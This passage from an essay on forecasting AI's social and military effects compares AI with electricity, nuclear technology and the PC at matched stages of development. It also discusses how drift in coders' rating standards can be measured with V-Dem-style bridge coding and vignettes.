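| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates are moving closer, and the gap between them has almost halved in two years, but it is still longer than the time from 2024 to the nearer date. The answers were already more than 18 months old when they appeared. About one in ten of those invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

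A more recent survey used a third definition.

Suppose the question date in the example about military dominance is 2047. With the 2023 survey answers for high-level machine intelligence, the chance that the condition holds by then is 50 percent, and the forecast is 35 percent. For full automation of labour, the survey gave 10 percent by 2037 and 50 percent by 2116. If the chance rises steadily between those years, it is about 15 percent in 2047, and the forecast is about 18 percent. Switching from the first definition to the second roughly halves the forecast, even though many people would describe the two events in the same words.

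The wording has less effect on the early end of the distribution. The 2023 respondents gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, a difference of ten years instead of 69. The survey's choice of definition therefore matters less to someone planning for the earliest plausible arrival than to someone who wants a central estimate.

### Can anything count against it?

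Critics also complain that arguments from advanced AI are self-sealing. If a sceptic points out that earlier technologies took decades to spread, a defender can reply that none of them was superintelligent, so the record doesn't apply. If the sceptic names a particular obstacle, such as the time needed to rebuild factories, the defender can say that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around it. Nobody has specified the system in detail, so the defender can always suppose one more difference, and no observation will ever lower the probability of catastrophe. Two people may then look at the same facts, put it at 1 percent and 50 percent, and have no way to settle the disagreement.

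The defender has a point, because past technologies are a reasonable guide to how quickly firms and households take up new products but a poorer guide to whether machines will be able to do all cognitive work. Electricity and television were never plausible candidates for doing that work, so their failure to do it is little evidence about AI. In both cases, it is useful to ask whether the past technologies had the mechanism that the forecast depends on.

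*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) credits philosophers with the observation that AGI is still hypothetical, so even a detailed understanding of current AI is not enough to say anything certain about what AGI will be like. This weakens the case of a sceptic who cites a chatbot's mistakes as proof that a future system will make them too. It equally weakens the case of a defender who relies on current AI's successes, and it leaves a coder no basis for confident values on ease of control or cost of entry. The observation justifies wide uncertainty, and it becomes self-sealing only when someone uses it to protect a high probability.

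Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and divide them by how they treat uncertainty. Strong transformationalists regard the transformation as inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that he was surer of the coming "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, than of the processes that would produce it. Weak transformationalists regard the transformation as probable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it depends on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, neither of which can be guaranteed in advance. The conditional forecast belongs in the weak group because its P(T) is below 1 and evidence can lower it.

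A date helps as well. In 1904 Henry Adams, an American historian, took the doubling rate of coal extraction as the pattern for a general law of acceleration, and by 1909 he was predicting that technological progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Because he gave a year, anyone can see that he was wrong. Karnofsky's estimate also has a date, and he wrote his second definition partly to help people judge whether transformative AI had arrived. If it hasn't arrived by 2036, that will be only weak evidence against him, because he put the probability at "at least 10 percent", but it would be strong evidence against someone who had said 90 percent. Shorter-term signs are more informative. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that people who expect slow progress should rethink once AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. A forecaster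 who expects transformative AI soon could use the same threshold and name a year by which she would lower her estimate if it hadn't been reached.

Other critics would give up analogies for future AI altogether. The popular comparison between developing AI and raising a lion cub, which is charming until it grows up, gives no reason to think AI resembles a lion rather than a golden retriever, which people also raise from a puppy. These critics prefer to extend current trends. They expect developers to keep training AI on human data, shaping it for human jobs and selecting the systems that people trust, and they expect regulators to watch more closely as the stakes grow.

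Defenders of analogy have two replies. First, this forecast also depends on a comparison, between future AI and today's AI, and calling it a simple extrapolation hides the choice of which features to extend. An analogy at least makes the comparison explicit. Second, extending current trends may work for a few years but is little help in predicting systems far beyond human ability. On this view, researchers who stay close to current evidence are studying what is easiest to observe, even if it doesn't answer the question. The two sides disagree mainly about whether transformative AI will be a continuation of today's systems or something of another kind, and a coder of transformative AI has to assume an answer before she can fill in most of the open attributes.

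The method of codings partly answers the complaint about lions, because a forecaster who has to list all the analogues and rate them by the same rules can't leave out the retriever. She could still choose values for the hypothetical AI that favour the lion, so she should write those values down before working out which analogues rank highest.

She should also record where each value came from. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 texts by technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. It argues that "AI" has become a political concept that raises expectations beyond what experience warrants and helps to bring about the future it describes. Most of the texts come from open enthusiasts or people predicting catastrophe, so the study offers little evidence about careful forecasters. But she can borrow its method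 of checking claims about AI against technical research. For instance, commentators often write as though chatbots learn from their conversations, but the most popular models of the time kept the same weights after training. She can mark each value as observed in existing systems, extrapolated from them, or assumed. If the forecast changes when she removes the assumed values, a critic knows which ones to dispute.

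## Which moments to compare: the forecast question and the age of past technologies

The arguments for describing deployed, near-term frontier and transformative AI conflict less than they seem to, because each kind of AI suits a different kind of question. A simple rule might reconcile them: describe the AI that will exist when the causes of the forecast event are operating. For example, a question about cyberattacks in 2028 calls for coding that year's frontier systems, as advised earlier.

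The rule refers to causes because they can operate long before the question date. The US Navy could have adopted radio as early as 1899, but Ding and Dafoe report that full integration took another 15 years because senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority on board. A forecaster in 1899 with a question about naval communications in 1914 would have needed to know about both the radios and the senior officers of the years in between.

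### Trying the rule on three questions

Suppose the question is whether half of US firms will use AI by the end of 2027. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives the Census Bureau's figures for AI use in any business function as 17 percent in November 2025 and 24 percent by October 2026. At that pace, the share would be about a third at the end of 2027. To count as a user by then, a firm must have chosen a product, paid for it and persuaded somebody to work with it. Most will be using products that were on sale in 2026 or early 2027, so deployed systems are the right ones to compare with past technologies.

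A small change in the event would change the target. If the question were how many firms will let AI run a whole department without staff, few products in ordinary use would be relevant, and the coder would have to describe systems still in development.

Suppose the question is whether the leading states will sign a treaty by the end of 2032 that lets foreign inspectors check the training of frontier models. Negotiations would probably take years, so the causes might operate from about 2028 to 2032. The usual definition of near-term frontier systems covers only about the next three years, to 2029. Following the rule therefore means describing AI somewhere between the near-term frontier and transformative AI, for which there is little evidence.

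Two different kinds of AI would also affect the treaty. Inspectors would have to deal with the chips and data centres of 2032 and later. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the peace researcher Sophia Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works for lessons from nuclear history. Verification is a dominant theme, and many of the works describe AI as hard to inspect because it is software, changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses. Baker, one of the writers, thinks the difficulty could fall to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early.

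Governments, however, would sign because of what AI had already done or what they feared it would do next. The diplomats of 1946 were reacting to atomic bombs that had destroyed two cities, and several of the works that Hatz reviews note that nothing comparable has produced agreement about the risks of AI. If negotiators in 2030 fear a superintelligence that nobody has built, that fear will be one of the causes of any treaty they sign. The rule should therefore require the coder to describe both the AI that will exist when the causes operate and the AI that the people involved will then expect.

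For a catastrophe by 2100, even the amended rule doesn't give a single answer. The causes could operate in any of the 74 years after 2026, and the AI of 2030 may have little in common with the AI of 2090. Averaging the descriptions doesn't help. If AI's autonomy were low (0) for 20 of those years and high (1) for the other 54, the average would be 0.73, which is not the value in any year. Describing only transformative AI leaves out an earlier catastrophe, such as a terrorist group using a published model to make a pathogen, while describing only deployed systems leaves out most of the century. The forecaster has to divide the period and describe the AI of each part separately.

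The rule is also circular over long periods. To say when the causes of a catastrophe will operate, a coder has to know when dangerous AI will arrive, which is much of what she is trying to forecast. This hardly matters for forecasts of one or two years, because most of the systems that will be in use are already on sale.

### Attributes that held and attributes that drifted

Choosing the target carefully matters only for attributes whose values change. If AI is general whichever system a coder describes, she can write 1 for generality without choosing a system. The table sorts seven attributes by whether their values have stayed the same since around 2015. Most of the evidence comes from sources discussed earlier.

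| Attribute | Earlier evidence | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 2018: comparable to electricity | 2024: about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models | Stable |
| Civilian role | 2017: private funding far above the US government's | 2025: powerful companies finance the largest projects | Stable |
| Ease of copying a finished model | 2018: finished algorithms are software and spread easily | 2024: anyone can copy published weights | Stable |
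| Autonomy | 2018: programs for single tasks, such as playing Go | 2026: software tasks that take a person about a week, at a 50% success rate | Drifted up |
| Fixed cost of a frontier model | 2018: "potentially significant" | 2025: spending on training had doubled every year for nearly a decade | Drifted up |
| Price of a given level of ability | 2022: $20 per million tokens | 2024: $0.07 per million tokens | Drifted down |
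| Share of US firms using AI | 2023: 3.7% | 2026: 24%, on a broader question | Drifted up |

Ease of control and destructive potential are missing because writers disagree too much about their present values for anyone to say whether they have changed.

In the earlier example with four technologies, the drift in fixed cost reversed the forecast, while the civilian role, which is stable, made no difference. That is partly an accident of the example, but a forecaster short of time should recode cost and autonomy and can probably reuse an old coding of generality. She should still check the stable attributes occasionally. AI's civilian role, for example, would shrink quickly if governments took over the largest training projects, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

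### A forecast from 2018, eight years on

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, followed something like the matching rule in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He asked which kind of AI would affect the military balance over the next two decades, and chose narrow AI, meaning systems built for one constrained task, such as the Go program AlphaGo. He thought narrow applications were the most likely to matter to armed forces in that period, and experts disagreed about whether more general systems were decades or centuries away. He cited a survey in which, as he put it, only half of AI researchers thought an AI could write a best-selling book by 2049.

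His article is a good test because it contains both unconditional and conditional statements, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

| Statement in 2018 | Form | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a weapon | Flat | Holds |
| A trained algorithm needs far less computing power than its training did | Flat | Holds |
| Narrow applications are the most likely to affect militaries over two decades | Flat, but hedged | Doubtful |
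| China is spending much more than the United States on AI research | Flat | Depends on whose spending counts |
| If computing power prices out all but the wealthiest, AI could help the rich get richer | Conditional | Condition met for building frontier models; effect on military power unclear |
| If hardware costs stay out of reach in most countries, AI will spread only deliberately, such as through trade or agreements between states, or by espionage | Conditional | Condition met at the frontier, but companies also published models |

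Horowitz's choice of narrow AI has held up worst. He defines a narrow system as one with no prospect of doing anything beyond its one task. ChatGPT, which can write poems and computer programs, came out four years into his two-decade period. He could still be right about armed forces, because his period lasts until about 2038 and a program that recognises vehicles in drone footage may change a war more than a chatbot does. But after ChatGPT, a coder could no longer treat "narrow" as a description of AI in general. Horowitz asked the right question but misjudged how soon the technology would change, and anyone who uses the matching rule can make the same mistake.

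The claim about Chinese spending has become useless without being refuted, because it is unclear whether it covers spending by governments or by companies. Esposito and Zhang, citing Stanford's AI Index, put private US investment in AI at $109 billion in 2024 and $286 billion in 2025, so the comparison would depend heavily on whether private money counts.

Conditional statements did somewhat better than unconditional ones on the cost of computing power, the attribute that changed most. Horowitz wrote that if computing got cheaper, countries with advanced technology companies would gain access to AI sooner than others. If hardware stayed too expensive for companies in most countries, AI would spread more slowly and the innovators would keep their lead. Both conditions came true, as matching an old system got cheaper while building the best new one stayed too expensive for most. Because he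 had identified the deciding variable, a reader in 2026 can still use his reasoning with current costs.

However, he missed an important possibility. He expected that expensive hardware would leave only deliberate routes, such as trade and agreements between states, or spying. Hardware did turn out to be expensive, but although he mentioned that Google had released TensorFlow, a set of tools for building AI systems, he did not mention that companies might spend large sums on training a model and then give away the weights.

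Conditional forecasts also last longer partly because they rule out less. Horowitz's two possibilities covered most of what could happen to the cost of hardware, so no trend in that cost could have refuted the pair. If he had given a probability for each, readers could now check whether he favored the right one. His best unconditional statements were more informative and still held up, but they were about generality and ease of copying, which are stable. Based on this one article, forecasters can state stable attributes unconditionally but should attach an "if" and a probability to changing ones.

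Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread later. Ding and Dafoe, arguing that general-purpose technologies do not level the military balance, quote Horowitz's sentence about commercially driven AI narrowing the gap between countries. They keep the "if" but don't mention his other scenario, in which AI made only for military use leaves competition to the leading powers, without what he calls a broader levelling. A coder working only from the quotation would record him as predicting levelling.

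### Comparing technologies at the same age

Horowitz also pointed out that most research on technology and world politics deals with mature technologies such as nuclear weapons, while AI was so young that its use in war was not yet comparable even to the first use of the tank in the First World War. Comparing young AI with mature technologies can mislead badly. His example is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918 and expected to use mainly to launch spotter planes for its battleships. Someone rating the carrier then would have called it an accessory, but Japan and the United States later used carriers as floating airfields and changed naval warfare.

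Stage matching tries to make the comparison fairer by using the older technology's values from when it was about as developed as AI is now. In the similarity formula, it separates the date of the codings from the date of the outcome:

p = Σ s(x, xᵢ(a)) yᵢ(a + m) / Σ s(x, xᵢ(a))

Here x is the coding of AI today, a is AI's current age, and xᵢ(a) is the coding of the i-th past technology at that age. The outcome yᵢ(a + m) is 1 if the event had occurred for that technology by age a + m, where m is the number of years ahead the forecaster is looking. For example, she compares AI today with electricity at the same age, then looks up what happened to electricity next.

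An old technology is harder to code at the time it was new than at the time it was mature. Electricity changed armed forces mostly through searchlights, telephones, radio and the control of guns, but the early predictions that Ding and Dafoe collect were about weapons. An 1889 publication predicted engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield, and one from 1896 predicted rays of destruction. A 1911 magazine described a war in 1950 in which electric currents would explode ammunition stores from afar and guns would be obsolete. A coder who relied on the commentators of 1896 would have rated electricity high on destructive potential, while a coder with hindsight would stress its generality.

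The fairer comparison depends on the attribute. A coder can look up what electricity cost in 1896, or how many factories used it, and compare those figures with AI's. Nobody can yet judge AI's destructive potential in hindsight, so the closest match for opinions about it in 2026 is what people thought of electricity's in 1896. Such opinions have a poor record, which is a reason to keep the weight on that attribute low.

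Stage matching, which compares a young technology with an old one at a similar stage, has had at least one success. In the 1980s, the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, the historian of the dynamo, replied in 1990 that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity. He was right to be patient, since US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

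However, productivity picked up only about 25 years after the first microprocessor appeared in 1971, compared with nearly 40 years for the dynamo. A forecaster who had added 40 years to 1971 would have predicted gains in 2011, about 15 years too late. David's comparison worked because he matched the stage at which firms had bought the machines but had not yet reorganised, without assuming that the next stage would take equally long.

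### Which year of the nuclear age

Comparisons with nuclear technology use several different years. Hendrycks and colleagues start in 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" and Leo Szilard, who read the remark the next day, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. They add that J. Robert Oppenheimer and others later recognised the double nature of their work, then write, "Today, AI is at a similar stage." It is unclear whether they mean 1933 or the 1940s.

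Elsewhere they place AI later still, as in their comparisons with the Manhattan Project and uranium. They also propose a form of deterrence in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, modelled on mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They write in the abstract that this arrangement already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but in the introduction that it "could emerge".

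Some of these dates are compatible if they refer to different targets. Superintelligence in 2025 was an idea without a working example, as the bomb was in 1933, while chips were already a scarce material that governments wanted to control. Deployed AI was unlike nuclear physics in 1933. Scientists didn't discover fission until 1938, so Szilard had no product to sell, whereas hundreds of millions of people were already using AI when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote.

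Hatz found a similar variety in the research literature. Some studies examine the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test in 1945. During that period, scientists knew a bomb was possible in theory, and a few tried to slow or conceal the work. Others look at 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed handing nuclear technology to an international body. Many recent studies use later developments, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the non-proliferation treaty and arms control agreements.

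Hatz suggests that this apparent shift towards later stages reflects the rapid development of AI, and warns that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it. The evidence for a shift is modest. Studies based on later nuclear strategy, mostly about military AI, also appeared early, and her review includes only works that make recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks. She also suggests that the EU's AI Act and new government safety institutes may have prompted the studies of domestic regulation. Some of the shift may therefore reflect what policymakers wanted to know rather than AI having reached a later stage.

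The choice of comparison year matters a great deal for the inspection treaty. The forecast runs six years, from 2026 to 2032, so the forecaster picks the year in nuclear history that AI now resembles and checks whether states had an inspection treaty six years later.

| Nuclear year matched with AI in 2026 | Six years later | Was there a treaty with inspections? |
|---|---|---|
| 1933, Szilard's idea | 1939 | No |
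| 1938, discovery of fission | 1944 | No |
| 1945, first bomb | 1951 | No; the American plan for international control had failed |
| 1964 | 1970 | Yes; the non-proliferation treaty, for states without nuclear weapons |
| 1981 | 1987 | Yes; the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for the United States and the Soviet Union |

All the early years count against a treaty and both later ones count in favour, so the nuclear analogue can support either forecast, depending on which year is matched to AI today. Writers often make that match in a single sentence. The later years are also imperfect precedents, because the non-proliferation treaty did not open the superpowers' own weapons factories to inspectors, and a treaty on frontier training would presumably need inspections of that kind.

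A better approach is to ask what made the later treaties possible. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the superpowers agreed on non-proliferation only after each had become vulnerable to the other and both gained from limiting the spread of weapons. If so, a forecaster should compare moments when rivals were similarly vulnerable to each other, rather than moments the same number of years after a discovery. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI rivals are already close to mutual vulnerability because their data centres are easy to sabotage. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will agree until they share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean. Diplomats and intelligence agencies can look for evidence that bears on this disagreement.

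### How old is AI?

Comparing technologies at the same age requires a starting date for each, and AI has several possible ones. The field got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. AlexNet, an image-recognition program, showed the power of large neural networks in 2012, and ChatGPT brought language models to the public in 2022. Depending on the date chosen, AI is 70, 14 or 4 years old in 2026. For electricity, the starting date is 1882, when Edison's central station opened. The table's last column forecasts when AI's productivity gains would appear by adding 40 years, the delay seen with the dynamo, to each of AI's starting dates.

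| AI counted from | AI's age in 2026 | Electricity at that age | What electricity was like | Forecast date of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 1952 | Three decades after US electrification took off | 1996 |
| 2012 | 14 | 1896 | A new line carried power from Niagara Falls | 2052 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1886 | Engineers had just developed the transformer | 2062 |

The first row is wrong, since nobody credits AI with a surge in productivity in 1996. It also compares different kinds of events, the start of a research field and the opening of a power station. A closer match for the Dartmouth workshop might be Michael Faraday's 1831 discovery of electromagnetic induction, which generators depend on. Seventy years after that discovery was 1901.

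Other like-for-like pairs give similar years. Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, divide each technology's history into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. Their breakthroughs are AlexNet for AI and Edison's lamp and power station, dated 1879 to 1882, for electricity, which puts AI today where electricity was in 1893 to 1896. Their first usable products are OpenAI's language model GPT-2, announced in February 2019, and the Niagara line of 1896, which puts AI today where electricity was in 1903.

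Once the pairs are of the same kind, the matching years run from 1893 to 1903 instead of from 1886 to 1952. The agreement may be partly luck, and each pair depends on a judgement about which events are alike. But the whole narrower range falls well before the electrification of American industry took off in the 1920s. Eight years after Niagara, electric motors supplied only about a tenth of factory power. A forecaster who accepts the analogy should conclude that AI is early in its spread, but be wary of the exact year.

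The analogy does not determine how long the remaining stages will last. Esposito and Zhang find that the time from breakthrough to usable product fell from fourteen years for electricity to six for computing and for AI. They also say that the time from usable product to mass standard has stayed at about four years, but they give both dates only for the personal computer and AI, so only two technologies support this claim.

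### Years since launch or level of use

The choice of starting date affects even short, well-measured histories. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 with questions modelled on those the government began asking about computers in 1984. They counted from what they took to be each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022. In the paper's February 2025 version, about 27 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in late 2024, against 25 percent who used computers at work in 1984. They concluded that AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC had.

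In a footnote, Bick and colleagues acknowledge that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and that counting from then would make the PC's spread look slower. They chose the IBM machine because it was the first to sell more than a million units. They also set the dates partly by asking ChatGPT when each technology's first mass-market product came out. AI could also be dated from GPT-2, as Esposito and Zhang do. Different combinations of start dates give quite different estimates of how long each technology took to reach about a quarter of workers.

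| PC counted from | AI counted from | Years for the PC | Years for AI | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 2022 | 3 | 2 | AI, by 1 year |
| 1977 | 2022 | 7 | 2 | AI, by 5 years |
| 1977 | 2019 | 7 | 5½ | AI, by 1½ years |
| 1981 | 2019 | 3 | 5½ | PC, by 2½ years |

The last row is hard to defend because it combines a late start for the PC with an early one for AI. Counting from 1977 for the PC and 2022 for AI has the opposite problem, since hobbyists' computers and ChatGPT were not at the same stage. Both consistent pairings show AI slightly ahead.

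Revisions to the surveys matter almost as much. Bick and colleagues put overall use of generative AI in late 2024 at just under 40 percent in the February 2025 version of their paper, but at 45 percent in another version, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The higher figure fits *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2025), which reports 54.6 percent after a rise of 10 points in a year. For use at work, Esposito and Zhang take 33 percent for mid-2024 and 45 percent for the second quarter of 2026 from the same team's tracker. If 33 percent is right, AI was already well ahead of the PC at a similar age, and "about as fast" understates its spread.

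The internet comparison also depends on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang note that 45 percent is about the share of workers who used the internet at work six years after its commercial opening, and they describe AI's spread as fast but not without precedent. They count seven years for AI, starting from GPT-2, but if the count starts from ChatGPT, AI took only three and a half. Anthropic (2025), in a report on the use of its own products, says that AI reached in two years the level of adoption that took the internet about five. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but Bick and colleagues also found that generative AI had spread faster overall than the internet.

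Breadth and depth of use can also be at different stages. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a column by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis (2026), reports that more than 80 percent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 percent have at least half. AI looks well into its spread by the first measure but much younger by the second, so a coder should match the stage separately for each attribute.

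Researchers can avoid choosing starting dates by matching technologies at the same level of use. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, used European surveys to find the share of people in each country who used generative AI in 2025, and then the year when internet use was within five percentage points of that share. In Spain, for instance, 37.9 percent of people used generative AI in 2025, so he matched it with 2003, when 36.6 percent used the internet. He then compared the gap in use between highly educated people and people with little formal education for each technology.

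The median gap was about 29 percentage points for AI and 56 for the internet, and the gap was smaller for AI in 15 of the 16 countries he could match. But Bick and colleagues had found that the education pattern of AI users in the United States closely resembled that of early PC users. Both results can be true because they cover different continents and different older technologies. Whether history seems to repeat itself may therefore depend on which technology, and which moment, the forecaster compares.

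Watanabe could not match 19 of the 35 countries, mostly because the internet was already too widespread there when the surveys began, so the countries that adopted it early are missing. When he matched countries in ways that took account of changes in education levels, only seven or eight remained and the difference shrank to about 10 points. Matching by level also cannot show whether AI is spreading faster or slower, because it compares the technologies at the moments when they had the same share of users. A forecaster can use it to ask who the users are, what they pay or how much they rely on the technology, but she needs calendar dates for questions about speed.

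## Telling change in the technology from change in the people describing it

Suppose coders in 2015 rated that year's AI for autonomy on a scale from 1, for a tool that needs constant direction, to 10, for a system that could run an organisation alone, and gave it a 2. Coders in 2026 use the same scale and give that year's AI a 7. The 5-point difference may not measure how much autonomy rose, because the two groups may have understood the scale differently. The coders of 2015 had never seen a program work on a software project for a day, and a phone that set an alarm on request may have seemed fairly independent to them.

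### Splitting the five points

One more rating helps a good deal. Ask the coders of 2026 to rate the AI of 2015 as well, and suppose they give it a 1. Write R(c, s) for the rating that coders in year c give to the system of year s. Then

raw change = R(2026, 2026) − R(2015, 2015) = 7 − 2 = 5

change in the technology = R(2026, 2026) − R(2026, 2015) = 7 − 1 = 6

change in standards = R(2026, 2015) − R(2015, 2015) = 1 − 2 = −1

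The last two lines add up to the first because the extra rating cancels out. In these invented numbers, AI gained 6 points of autonomy, but its rating rose by only 5 because coders had become stricter. Asking today's coders to rate earlier systems is called back-coding. METR did something similar with measurements when it enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of old models.

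Suppose coders in 2015 rated that year's AI 2, and coders in 2026 rate the AI of 2015 at 1 and the AI of 2026 at 7. The rating of current AI rose by 5 points. By the standards of 2026, the technology gained 6 points, and the change in standards lowered the rating by 1. Nobody can collect the rating that the coders of 2015 would have given the AI of 2026. If it would have been 9, the technology gained 7 points by their standards, and the change in standards lowered the rating by 2. The two splits agree only if coders became stricter by the same amount for the AI of both years.

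A scale meant to last needs spare room at the bottom as well as the top. A coder who thinks the AI of 2015 deserves less than 1 can't record that, and by 2030 coders may give a 1 to the AI of both 2015 and 2020, which would hide the progress between them.

The same problem affects the analogues. Suppose a forecaster uses a 2015 file that rates aircraft autopilots 4, while today's coders would rate them 3. The old rating makes autopilots look too similar to AI, which is rated 7. If she rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and sets k at 1, the autopilot's weight is 0.72 instead of 0.64. That is a small error, but if she codes everything from 4 upwards as high, the old rating puts autopilots in the same category as AI and the new one does not. She should therefore recode the analogues whenever she recodes AI.

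### Evidence that standards drift

The best-known experiments on drifting standards use coloured dots. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the others, the share of blue dots was 50 percent for the first 200 trials, then fell in steps to 6 percent. By the end, students who saw fewer blue dots were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other students' answers had hardly changed.

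Warning students that blue dots would become rarer did not remove the shift. In another version with 91 students, some were asked to stay consistent, and some of those could also win $10 for being among the five most consistent. The estimated shift was somewhat larger with the instruction alone than with neither the instruction nor the money, and about 30 percent smaller with both. The shift also appeared when students judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were ethical.

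In the version of the experiment most relevant to AI, the share of blue dots rose from 6 to 50 percent, and students became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue. Systems that act without supervision have also become more common since 2015. If the result carries over, coders' idea of autonomy has narrowed and they now give borderline systems lower ratings, which is the same direction as the −1 in the example. But the experiment tested 22 students judging dots in a single sitting, so it doesn't show how large the drift would be for experts applying a written scale over a decade.

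Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, doubt that the effect is universal. They cite studies in which it appeared when people judged women's body sizes but not men's, which suggests that it depends partly on what people have absorbed from their culture. They also discuss the explanation that people may judge an item by its place in the range of things they have seen and by its rank among them. If so, coders would rate the AI of 2015 lower now than they first did, because it was then near the top of the range and is now near the bottom.

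In later experiments, people who learned after each answer whether they had been right drifted the other way, becoming less willing to use the label that had become rare. Coders of AI hardly ever get such feedback, because there are no agreed correct answers for autonomy, so the experiments without feedback are the closer match.

### How the Varieties of Democracy project compares its coders

Political scientists have worked on this problem for years because they rate countries over long periods. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, at the University of Gothenburg asks experts to rate political institutions back to 1900, and for 91 countries and former states back to 1789. For example, experts rate how free citizens were from political killings on a scale from 0, where the state kills opponents systematically, to 4, where it never kills them. The project aims for five experts per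 country, each working alone.

In *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) explain how the project combines these ratings. The model assumes that each country in each year has a true level z on a continuous scale. An expert perceives that level with some error, then turns her perception into a category using her own cut-off points. The probability that expert r chooses category k is

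P(rating = k) = F((τᵣ,ₖ − z) / σᵣ) − F((τᵣ,ₖ₋₁ − z) / σᵣ)

Here τᵣ,ₖ is the point above which she moves from category k to the next category up, σᵣ is the typical size of her errors, and F is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose two experts both perceive a level of 0.5, but one moves from category 2 to 3 at 0.3 and the other at 0.8. The first writes 3 and the second writes 2, although they agree about the country.

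If each expert rated only her own country, a high rating could mean either that the country is free or that the expert is lenient. The model therefore needs cases that several experts have rated, which V-Dem gets in four main ways. The last column suggests an AI equivalent for each.

| Tool | What V-Dem's experts do | A version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge coding | An expert on one country also rates another over a long period; about 600 have done this | A coder who rates AI also rates aircraft and the internet |
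| Overlap coding | Experts on the years before 1900 also rate about 20 later years | The coders of 2015 and of 2026 both rate the AI of 2020 |
| Anchor years | New experts also rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 | New coders also rate the AI of 2012, 2016, 2020 and 2023 |
| Anchoring vignettes | Experts rate short descriptions of imaginary cases, with no country or date | Coders rate short descriptions of imaginary systems |

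The overlap years gave the clearest evidence that real experts apply different standards. Many historians who specialised in the period before 1900 scored the same countries higher for 1900 to 1920 than experts on the modern period did. Pemstein and colleagues think the historians were used to worse conditions, so the early twentieth century looked better to them. Coders from 2015 were presumably in a similar position, having seen mostly systems with little autonomy. The comparison is imperfect because it involves two groups of experts at about the same time, not one group over time. But it is more relevant than the dots because the people were specialists using written definitions.

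V-Dem corrects for this when it sets the model's starting estimates. If a historian's average for the overlap years is 2.4 and the modern experts' average is 1.9, V-Dem subtracts 0.5 from the historian's scores. The model then adjusts the starting estimates using the actual ratings and the vignettes. Small jumps often remain where the modern ratings begin, and Pemstein and colleagues warn that the correction may be incomplete.

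A vignette for AI might read: "A program answers customers' emails about refunds. It pays claims of up to $100 by itself and passes larger ones to a member of staff, who also checks one reply in twenty." If one group of coders gives this a 6 for autonomy and a later group gives it a 4, the coders' standards have tightened by two points in that part of the scale, since the program described has not changed.

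Vignettes must be introduced early to be useful, though. V-Dem added them only in 2015 and 2016, after its first wave of coding, starting with 116 vignettes for 31 questions. It has since replaced those that experts ranked inconsistently. It seems that nobody asked the people who described AI in 2015 to rate vignettes, so a project that begins now can support comparisons from 2026 onwards but can't recover the standards those people used.

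The model gives each expert one set of cut-offs per question, so it accounts for differences between experts but not for changes in one expert's standards. This matters for AI. If a coder's standards shifted while she rated AI every year from 2015 to 2026, her ratings would hide the shift. Asking her to rate a few of the earlier years again would reveal some of it.

V-Dem also counts a stretch of years in which no expert's rating changed as a single observation, because its experts can apply one value to many years by dragging the mouse. If it counted each year separately, decades of repeated agreement would lead the model to estimate that the experts were very reliable. Similarly, a coder who writes 1 for AI's generality in each of the twelve years from 2015 to 2026 has probably made one judgement.

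### Today's coders know what came later

Hindsight can bias back-coding, and no statistical model removes that bias. A coder in 2026 who rates GPT-2, released in 2019, knows that it led to ChatGPT, so she may rate it as more general than most people would have at the time. Hindsight can also lower a rating, as when the voice assistants of 2015 look feeble beside the agents of 2026. The −1 in the example may therefore reflect both stricter standards and knowledge of later events, and a reader can't separate the two from the ratings.

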